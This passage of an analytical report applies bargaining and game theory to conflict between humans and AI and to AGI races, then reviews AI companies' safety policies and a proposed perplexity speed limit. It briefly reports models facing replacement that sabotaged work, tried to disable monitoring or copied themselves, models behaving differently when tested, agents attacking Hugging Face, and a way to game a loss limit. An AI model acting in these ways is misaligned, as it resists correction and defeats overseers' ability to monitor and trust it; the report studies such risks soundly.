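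The objection to assuming a calculating opponent applies fully here, because Goldstein assumes that both sides will mostly act rationally in pursuit of their goals, which is close to the assumption that Green attacked. American analysts misjudged the Soviet missile force even though they could study decades of Soviet conduct, and nobody has any record of how an AI with power comparable to humanity's behaves in a crisis.

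An AI can keep a bargain only if its goals stay roughly the same from when it makes the agreement to when it has to honour it. Goldstein argues that AI systems will have goals and that these may conflict with ours, but he gives no evidence that the goals will be stable. Experiments on the consistency of models' goals have had mixed results. Developers also replace their models frequently, and a new model may not want what its predecessor agreed to.

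It is also unclear who would bargain. When Goldstein posted the introduction to his paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that he treats humans as one party and AI as another. He replied that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, powerful enough to compete with states. In the paper he imagines AI workers who go on strike, then pool their money, and eventually run police forces and collect taxes.

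OpenAI's agents organised themselves within days to attack Hugging Face, so his assumption about collective action is not far-fetched. But they coordinated poorly, and a group needs more unity to keep a promise than to cause damage.

Another reader compared an AI catastrophe to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. If that is right, bargaining theory doesn't help, and the objection that matters is that strategists neglect accidents.

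The misread-signal objection is at least as serious. Fearon explains that statements between rivals often achieve little because a government that loses nothing by making an announcement will say whatever gets it the best terms, so its rival learns nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. A rival learns more from a signal if sending it involves losses or risks that would deter a less determined government, as mobilising an army does, but such a signal can also start the war it was meant to prevent.

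Being believed would probably be the hardest condition for a successful signal to meet, whether it came from an AI or from humans. An AI could declare peaceful intentions, but a hostile AI would do the same. Accepting an off switch would be more convincing, but it would leave the AI at the mercy of humans whose intentions it might not trust. Humans would also have trouble making credible promises. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so an AI would have good reason to suspect that a generous offer was another test.

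### Why an AI might fit the theory better

A defender of the strategists could reply that AI systems may fit their theory better than governments did. Governments consist of people with different aims, whereas training rewards a single system for particular results, which might make it weigh costs and benefits more consistently. Goldstein cites models that can plan and that do well on tests of understanding what other people believe. But a system could be very good at both without having a stable aim of its own.

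Developers can also study an AI in ways that no intelligence agency could study the Kremlin. They can run the same model through the same simulated crisis many times, change one detail and compare the results. They can also examine its internal activity and retrain it if they dislike what they find. This is the best reason to think that humans could understand an AI opponent better than they understood Soviet leaders, at least while they still control it. It is less reassuring if the model can tell when it is being tested, because it may then behave differently.

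A system with goals also has a reason to resist retraining that would change them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, count shutdown and retraining as attacks by humans. They cite experiments in which models learned that developers would replace them with systems that had different goals. Some introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring them, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere.

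### Legal rights as a way to peace

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, begin with the fact that AI systems are legally the property of the companies that make them. A company has strong reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, and the system has strong reason to prevent this. They represent the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the worst.

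They doubt that a law against deleting AI systems would be enough. Suppose that humans could exploit an obedient AI and get 5,000, leaving it nothing. The AI will obey only if the law gives it more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A law that transferred 1,500 to the AI would meet both conditions. But if exploitation were worth only 3,999, no transfer could meet both, because humans who gave up 1,000 would have 2,999 left. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, since every benefit to the AI would come at their expense.

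Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other, because no court would be left after a breach. But they could enforce a contract in which an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today, as evidence that trade encourages peace.

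Even with these rights, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope the law would act as a focal point, because publicly granting the rights would show that humans intended to trade. Rights would also give an AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties might deter it.

However, this result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, or giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counted for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total could never exceed 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, however long the trade continued. An AI that feared humans would cancel its rights would have good reason to discount future trade. The model also gives a conqueror a one-time gain while traders keep gaining, but a conqueror that could use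 the captured resources productively would keep gaining too. Fearon had noted that repeated dealings cannot keep the peace between two gunfighters who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, because the victim has no later chance to respond.

The most obvious objection is that a hostile AI could use its rights to grow rich and buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make a difference only for systems strong enough to threaten humans but not strong enough to ignore them. Without rights, they argue, these systems would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the war. They concede that the delay could make humans certain to lose a war they might otherwise have won. To reduce this danger, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and would not give them general rights to privacy or to copy themselves.

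Their answer assumes that war is the default. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including some under which attacking is not always the best choice. If an AI would have kept the peace without legal rights, granting them would increase its power without preventing a war. The proposal is therefore most attractive to someone who already thinks conflict is very likely.

### When one side is much stronger

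Bargaining theory applies only while each side can seriously hurt the other. Goldstein accepts that it would be no use with an AI vastly stronger than humanity, just as it does not explain what people do when they step on anthills. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.99, and the fighting would do it harm equal to only 0.001 of the stake. It would demand at least 0.989 of the stake, leaving humans at most 0.011.

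Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to cooperate with humans. Even if it were better than humans at every task, it might gain by paying them to maintain its computers while it did more valuable work. Economists call this comparative advantage. The argument fails if humans use up something the AI needs more than their labour, such as energy.

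Nobody knows how long humans and AI systems would remain roughly equal in power. Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide range. One reader of his post disputed this, and Goldstein's own argument about sudden improvements supports the reader. If AI systems gain power as quickly as Goldstein fears, they may become too strong for his model to apply before anyone has negotiated a bargain or passed a law.

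## A model of two states racing to build AGI

In Goldstein's account of war between humans and AI, the AI system is the opponent. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* by Tan (2026), a finance researcher, the opponents are two states, each able to switch on an AGI that will either work or ruin everyone. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when a rational state deploys. If he is right, convincing governments that AGI could kill everyone would not make them more careful.

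Researchers had been modelling such races for more than a decade. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows as the teams learn more about each other. Better information about the rival calmed people during the missile gap, but in a close technological race it may increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners.

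### When a state would deploy

Tan's model needs five quantities. The values on the right are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | The prize: what a working AGI is worth | Varies |
| *I* | The investment needed to deploy it | 10 |
| *D* | The cost of ruin to each state if the system fails | 100 or 1,000 |
| π | The chance that the system is safe | 0.5 |
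| *S* | The share of the prize that goes to the follower | 0 |

The state that deploys first, the leader, has an expected payoff of (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The other state, the follower, has an expected payoff of *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The follower avoids the deployment expense *I*, but it suffers the same loss *D* if the leader's system fails.

The leader's expected payoff is larger than the follower's when (1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*, because the term (1 − π)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels. A state will therefore rush to deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). Tan calls this value the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on the cost of ruin.

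Deployment is worth its risk only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls this the survival threshold, but it is really a break-even point, since a state above it may still be ruined.

| Cost of ruin (*D*) | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 |

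Tan calls the gap the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 60 and ruin is worth −100, deploying first is worth −30 and following is worth −50. If nobody deploys, both states get 0. Both would prefer that outcome, but each deploys because deploying first is better than following.

Making ruin ten times worse makes the region between the two thresholds ten times wider. The paper's Proposition 3 states this result but subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. The width is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, which grows from 100 to 1,000 in this example. The proposition's version falls from −100 to −1,000.

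The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts more patience. A firm that is unsure whether an expensive and irreversible project will work can often gain by waiting to learn more. Tan includes this kind of learning by assuming that π rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the first year of research brings π to 0.5, a second year brings it to 0.75. With a prize of 60 and a ruin cost of 100, the second year would raise the value of deploying from −30 to 10 for the leader, but a state can use that year only if its rival waits too.

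Tan places the current race between the United States and China in the suicide region. He does not estimate the prize, how bad ruin would be, or the chance of safety, so the placement is an illustration rather than a finding.

### Thinking oneself the safer of the two

The model becomes more alarming if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4. With *D* at 100, letting the rival go first has an expected loss of 60 instead of 50. The value of leading therefore rises by 10, an increase Tan calls the saviour premium. In general, the premium is *D* times the difference between the two chances of safety.

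A premium of 10 covers the whole investment, so the preemption threshold falls from 20 to 0. The state would deploy even if a working AGI were worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying a worse one. With *D* at 1,000, the premium is 100 and the threshold is −180. The severity of ruin matters again here, but it encourages deployment instead of caution, so the people most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

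If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Independent tests of both systems, run by someone both states trusted, could remove at least one side's premium.

Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, since it would only raise estimates of *D*. This does not quite follow from his model, because an accident would presumably also make people less confident that the next system is safe. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25 for both states, the preemption threshold would double to 40. That increase is small compared with a break-even threshold in the hundreds.

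### What happens to a state that waits

Tan contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, in which he assumes a state survives if it does not attack, so waiting is worth 0. Here π now means the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and attacking is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With the same numbers, *V* must exceed 120 when *D* is 100 and 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. The more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before attacking is worthwhile, as the theory of deterrence requires.

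These figures match the break-even thresholds for AGI because the two formulas are identical when *S* is 0. The cases differ only in what Tan compares with acting, which is peace for a nuclear power considering an attack and the rival's deployment for an AGI developer. If a state in Tan's race waits, its rival deploys and may ruin everyone anyway.

The whole result comes from this assumption. We can relax it by letting *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if we wait. If *S* is 0, waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and the threshold for deploying becomes (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*)/π.

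| Chance that the rival deploys if we wait | Threshold when *D* is 100 | Threshold when *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

The severity of the catastrophe cancels out only in the top row. If there is even a one in ten chance that the rival will hold back, a more severe catastrophe makes deployment considerably less attractive.

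Rapoport attacked this kind of assumption when he accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game. An analyst who assumes the rival is hostile when setting up the game will find that hostility is the best reply. Tan's game is not zero-sum, since both states lose if the system fails, but he gives the entire prize to one state and assumes the rival will deploy. With a prize of 60, the rival would also prefer that nobody deploy, and would deploy only because it expects us to.

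Tan could fairly answer that this is how an equilibrium works. If each state expects the other to deploy, both will deploy, and neither can avoid that outcome by waiting alone. But mutual restraint may also be an equilibrium, and a model that fixes the rival's choice in advance cannot show whether it is.

### RAND's version of the race

In 1950 two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma. Despite its title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also published by RAND, finds that the race may be a different game.

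In the model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

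If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − 0.2) × (100 − 20) = 24, whatever the other country does. When *c* is 10, this gain exceeds the shared cost, so both countries accelerate. The table below shows the payoffs when *c* is 40 instead, with Country 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
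| Country 1 is cautious | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

If Country 2 is cautious, Country 1 now does better by being cautious too (60 instead of 44). If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 should accelerate (20 instead of −4). Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries much prefer mutual caution. In general, mutual caution is stable whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is less than *c*.

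So in this model a large enough shared risk makes restraint possible, while in Tan's it makes no difference. The two results are consistent. When Country 2 accelerates, both of Country 1's options include the loss *c*, so it cancels, as *D* does in Tan's model. But when Country 2 is cautious, the danger exists only if Country 1 accelerates.

A country needs less trust in its rival to choose caution when the shared catastrophe is worse. With the same numbers, accelerating gains a country 24 for certain and loses it 40 only if the other country would have been cautious. Caution is therefore the better choice if the other country is more than 24/40, or 60 per cent, likely to be cautious. If *c* were 100, the threshold would be 24 per cent. In Tan's example with a prize of 60, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to wait, and with *D* at 1,000 the threshold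 falls to 4 per cent.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his are already in one, and the rival accelerates by default. He has a point, because companies and ministries that have spent years hurrying do not stop easily. But a state that is developing AGI quickly could still delay deploying a finished system if it thought the system had an even chance of ruining it. There is also little public evidence that China is racing at all.

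Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose their speed repeatedly, where AGI could arrive in any round. Each can then punish the other's acceleration by accelerating in later rounds. This supports caution if AGI is likely to be far off and the countries benefit more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both rush. It works only if they can detect cheating, and it works less well as AGI approaches because fewer rounds remain for punishment. Tan sees a similar problem with monitoring, since proof that a rival is nearly finished may set off a sprint, although proof that it is years behind lets the leader slow down.

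### Does a careful state reduce the danger?

Tan's cancellation also depends on the assumption that the follower could not change the chance of ruin. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, though they acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing. It treats pausing as fully safe and gives racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The loss from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning, and if that loss is large enough, a state does best to pause even if its rival is racing.

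Tan's figures can show why. With a prize of 60, deploying is worth 20 more than following. Suppose a state's own haste raised the overall chance of ruin by only five percentage points. When *D* is 100, this would add 5 to the state's expected loss, which is less than the 20 it gains by deploying. When *D* is 1,000, it would add 50, and the state should hold back even if its rival is certain to race. A second hurried project probably does add some risk, if only because there are then two systems that could fail.

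The outlook is worse when a catastrophe would do less harm. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other takes the opportunity to speed up. Governments also act on the risk they perceive, so a government that puts the harm from losing control at 5 when it is really 500 will race.

### Why racing may defeat itself

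*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of those who want the United States to race, but concludes that it should not. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. But then, as Rendall and colleagues also argue, China might attack an American project to stop it, and whoever commanded the finished system could become a dictator at home. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would also be disastrous. It would be more likely too, because such an advantage probably requires capabilities to improve extremely fast.

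They conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to cooperate if the other will. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will cooperate. Verification would not have to be perfect, and they expect that the enormous data centres required for such a project would be hard to hide, at least until developers can spread the work over many smaller sites.

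The payoffs are invented, and making a mutual race worth 1 and cooperation worth 10 makes trust easy. In another of their examples, the United States chooses to build superintelligence. It thinks that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the system, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and holding back carries 20 per cent, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent, it would hold back, so the decision again depends on what it expects its rival to do.

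An internal critique also persuades only people who apply their premises consistently. A government may believe that superintelligence will be all-powerful and that its own scientists can control it but the other side's cannot. Racing does not look self-defeating to that government, which makes Tan's saviour premium a serious difficulty for Katzke and Futerman.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deal most directly with the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever the other state does. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain of this, because they think no state could be certain. Racing makes the rival more likely to race too, because it gives the rival something to fear and persuades it that joint restraint is hopeless.

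They also doubt that the winner would take everything. If dominance requires a long lead, and rivals can steal models or copy methods, the follower keeps a share. In Tan's model, a follower's share of 0.3 would raise the preemption threshold from 20 to 50.

One of the tables in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument supports it less than they suggest. In the table, a state gets 3 if neither side races or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then never worse than restraint and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their argument therefore also needs the claims they make elsewhere, that cooperation has benefits of its own and that one country's restraint influences the other's.

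### Rivals who can slow down together

In most of these models, a state makes one choice and cannot change it later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more capable company's system gets ahead of that research, and it increases as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

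Suppose that profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies developed at full speed, and by 10 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Racing would add ten percentage points of growth, but it would leave the companies worse off overall if it exposed them to a risk of disaster averaging more than about 10 per cent a year.

Racing can be bad for two companies jointly and still attract each of them, so Fudenberg and Koh work out what self-interested companies would do. At low risk, they race. At intermediate risk, either racing or keeping pace with safety can be stable, depending on what each company expects of the other. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, partly because a company that pauses can count on its rival to fear disaster too. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival also wants to survive.

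However, restraint depends on the companies being able to see each other's progress. If each can hide its latest systems for a fixed period, one that abandons restraint can build a lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers keep some of their strongest systems private. The heads of several AI companies endorsed slowing down together in September 2026, but the model does not determine whether they judge the real risk high enough to follow through.

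### Changing what the winner gets

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and proposes changing the payoffs. If a treaty gave the follower half the prize, neither state would have a reason to go first at any value of *V*. A smaller share would be enough to make both states wait until deployment benefited them jointly. With *D* at 100, this share is about 45 per cent.

Tan would also make a developer deposit money that it would lose by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply at deployment because nobody would be left to collect it after a real catastrophe. In his equations, a penalty of 50 for an unsafe system raises the preemption threshold from 20 to 70. To make the developer take full account of both states' losses, the penalty would have to be twice the cost of ruin, which he concedes nobody could pay.

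Deposits could work for companies because governments can hold the money, but there is no authority above the United States and China to do the same for them. Sharing the prize has the weakness that Fearon identified in bargains between rising and declining powers. In the model, the winner dominates everyone else, so it would have little reason to hand over 45 per cent of the prize once it had won.

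### A fault that two parties can cause

If only one state could build AGI, the danger in Tan's model would be an ordinary engineering problem. The state would test and improve its system, then deploy it when the expected benefit exceeded the risk, without having to guess what anyone else intended.

Adding a second state changes this, even though the technical fault is the same. The first state can no longer protect itself by testing its own system thoroughly, because the other may deploy a worse one. How much its caution helps now depends on what the other government does, so each government has to predict the other's behavior. They can get these predictions wrong in familiar ways. They may assume that a divided rival is following a single plan, as American analysts did, or wrongly suspect that a pause for safety hides a secret project.

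With the same numbers, talk of a race could start one, as Rendall and colleagues warned. Suppose each state thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to hold back. With a prize of 60 and a ruin cost of 100, both wait. Then a minister in one state gives a speech about winning, and officials in the other lower their estimate to 30 per cent. The second state now does better to deploy, even though its system is as faulty as before.

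## AI companies' offers to slow down together

Tan's model of a race assumes that a state that waits cannot stop its rival from deploying. The leading American AI companies each have a safety policy that describes the dangers the company tests for and the safeguards it wants in place before it builds or releases a more capable model. These policies include a milder version of Tan's assumption. In 2026 the same companies began offering to slow down together, and each had to decide how much to believe the others.

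### Caution that depends on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust the requirements in its policy, the Preparedness Framework, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In a later announcement about new legal requirements, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

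The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because small increases from several companies can add up. If five companies each relaxed their safeguards enough to add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each could honestly call its own contribution small, but together they would add about five points.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, a commitment in the 2023 version of its policy that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. According to the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.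 Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive price, or that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

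| What Anthropic would have to know | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its own risks are contained | To match or exceed their safety, with delays if necessary |
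| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater expense | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the case people worry about most, a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and stresses that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic 2026). The second promise is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each was independently 80 per cent likely to have a convincing case, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Meanwhile, a competitor with the same clause would be waiting for evidence about Anthropic.

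The new policy is probably more honest than the old one, because a company might well have broken a promise to stop alone. But it makes Anthropic's precautions depend on its opinion of its rivals, which the old promise did not. If Anthropic wrongly believes that a competitor is careless or about to catch up, it can take fewer precautions as a direct result. American analysts made the same kind of mistake about Soviet missiles.

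Anthropic has added some protection against this. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with the risks other developers already impose, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. It must also describe what it knows about competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, when it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its use of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework twice, and version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. One review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This is also a problem for Anthropic's second promise, because Anthropic can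 hardly have strong evidence about a competitor that mostly assesses itself.

### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They also wanted an international framework, because no lab is in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

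OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the letter. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the amount of support as itself a reason for hope. The endorsements committed neither company to slow down, so by Fearon's reasoning about statements that don't bind the speaker, a rival should not have learned much from them.

The signatures are better evidence because employees of rival companies signed the same text under their own names, which shows what some people inside those companies think. No group of Soviet and American missile engineers did anything comparable in 1960. An executive who secretly broke a joint pause would need help from people who had publicly asked for the means to maintain one, and some of them might resign or reveal the breach.

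In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety.

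The accord was given deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Audits of internal controls could catch unheeded warnings like the one that preceded the July attack, but they would not by themselves show one company how fast another is developing AI.

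### Perplexity as a speed limit

To agree on a limit, the companies need something they can all measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose that the four tokens that actually came next had probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛. Multiplied together these make 1/256, and the fourth root of 1/256 is ¼, so on average the model gave the right token a probability of ¼. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, in this case 4. The model was as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

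perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A lower loss means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own source code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is common, the perplexity is about 2.7.

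Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included this idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, and Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they apparently want the race to continue below each limit.

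Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. He was the lead author of a 2020 paper, written with colleagues at OpenAI, on how predictably loss falls as models grow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, said he was eager to collaborate, and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit.

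Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures, which compare OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

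Pachocki had already listed among the weaknesses of his measure that models can become more capable at a fixed perplexity, along with the difficulty of comparing laboratories. In a forum post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much this matters. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the best models' capability did overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

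### Why an easily gamed number earns little trust

Most safety tests are designed to check whether a model can do something. A limit on loss gives a developer a reason to make its model look worse at predicting text than it is. Kaplan thinks a developer could do this by changing how it trains the model, without weakening the model and with almost no downside for itself.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give those tokens a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each one adds about 230 to the total loss, which raises the average by 230/500, or 0.46. A model with a true loss of 0.60 would have a measured loss of 1.06 and seem worse than GPT-3.5, although it would be nearly as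 useful. An inspector with access to the model would catch such a crude trick, but probably not every subtle adjustment to the training data.

An agreement to slow down depends on what each company believes about the others. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival is equally likely to be keeping to the limit or breaking it, and the rival reports a figure within the limit. If a cheat could produce such a figure only one time in ten, the report should raise OpenAI's confidence that the rival is complying from 50 to 91 per cent. If a cheat could do so nine times in ten, that confidence should rise only to 53 per cent. In RAND's example of a race, caution was worthwhile only if the rival was more than 60 per cent likely to be cautious, so the report would justify caution only in the first case.

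A limit can also change what companies compete on. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both then put more warheads on each missile. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning in the same way, which he thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and sees evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's training had this kind of fault when it accidentally rewarded cheating. So an agreement that reassured rival companies could make their AI systems more likely to go wrong.

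Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down. They also think it would be easier to hold a company to than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan would keep perplexity as a measure, but would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, but some of these are harder to measure than perplexity, so companies would have more room to argue about the results.

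### Evidence that could help a rival

METR, the non-profit whose researchers investigated the July attack, had meanwhile studied Anthropic's progress using the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase in speed probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

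Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

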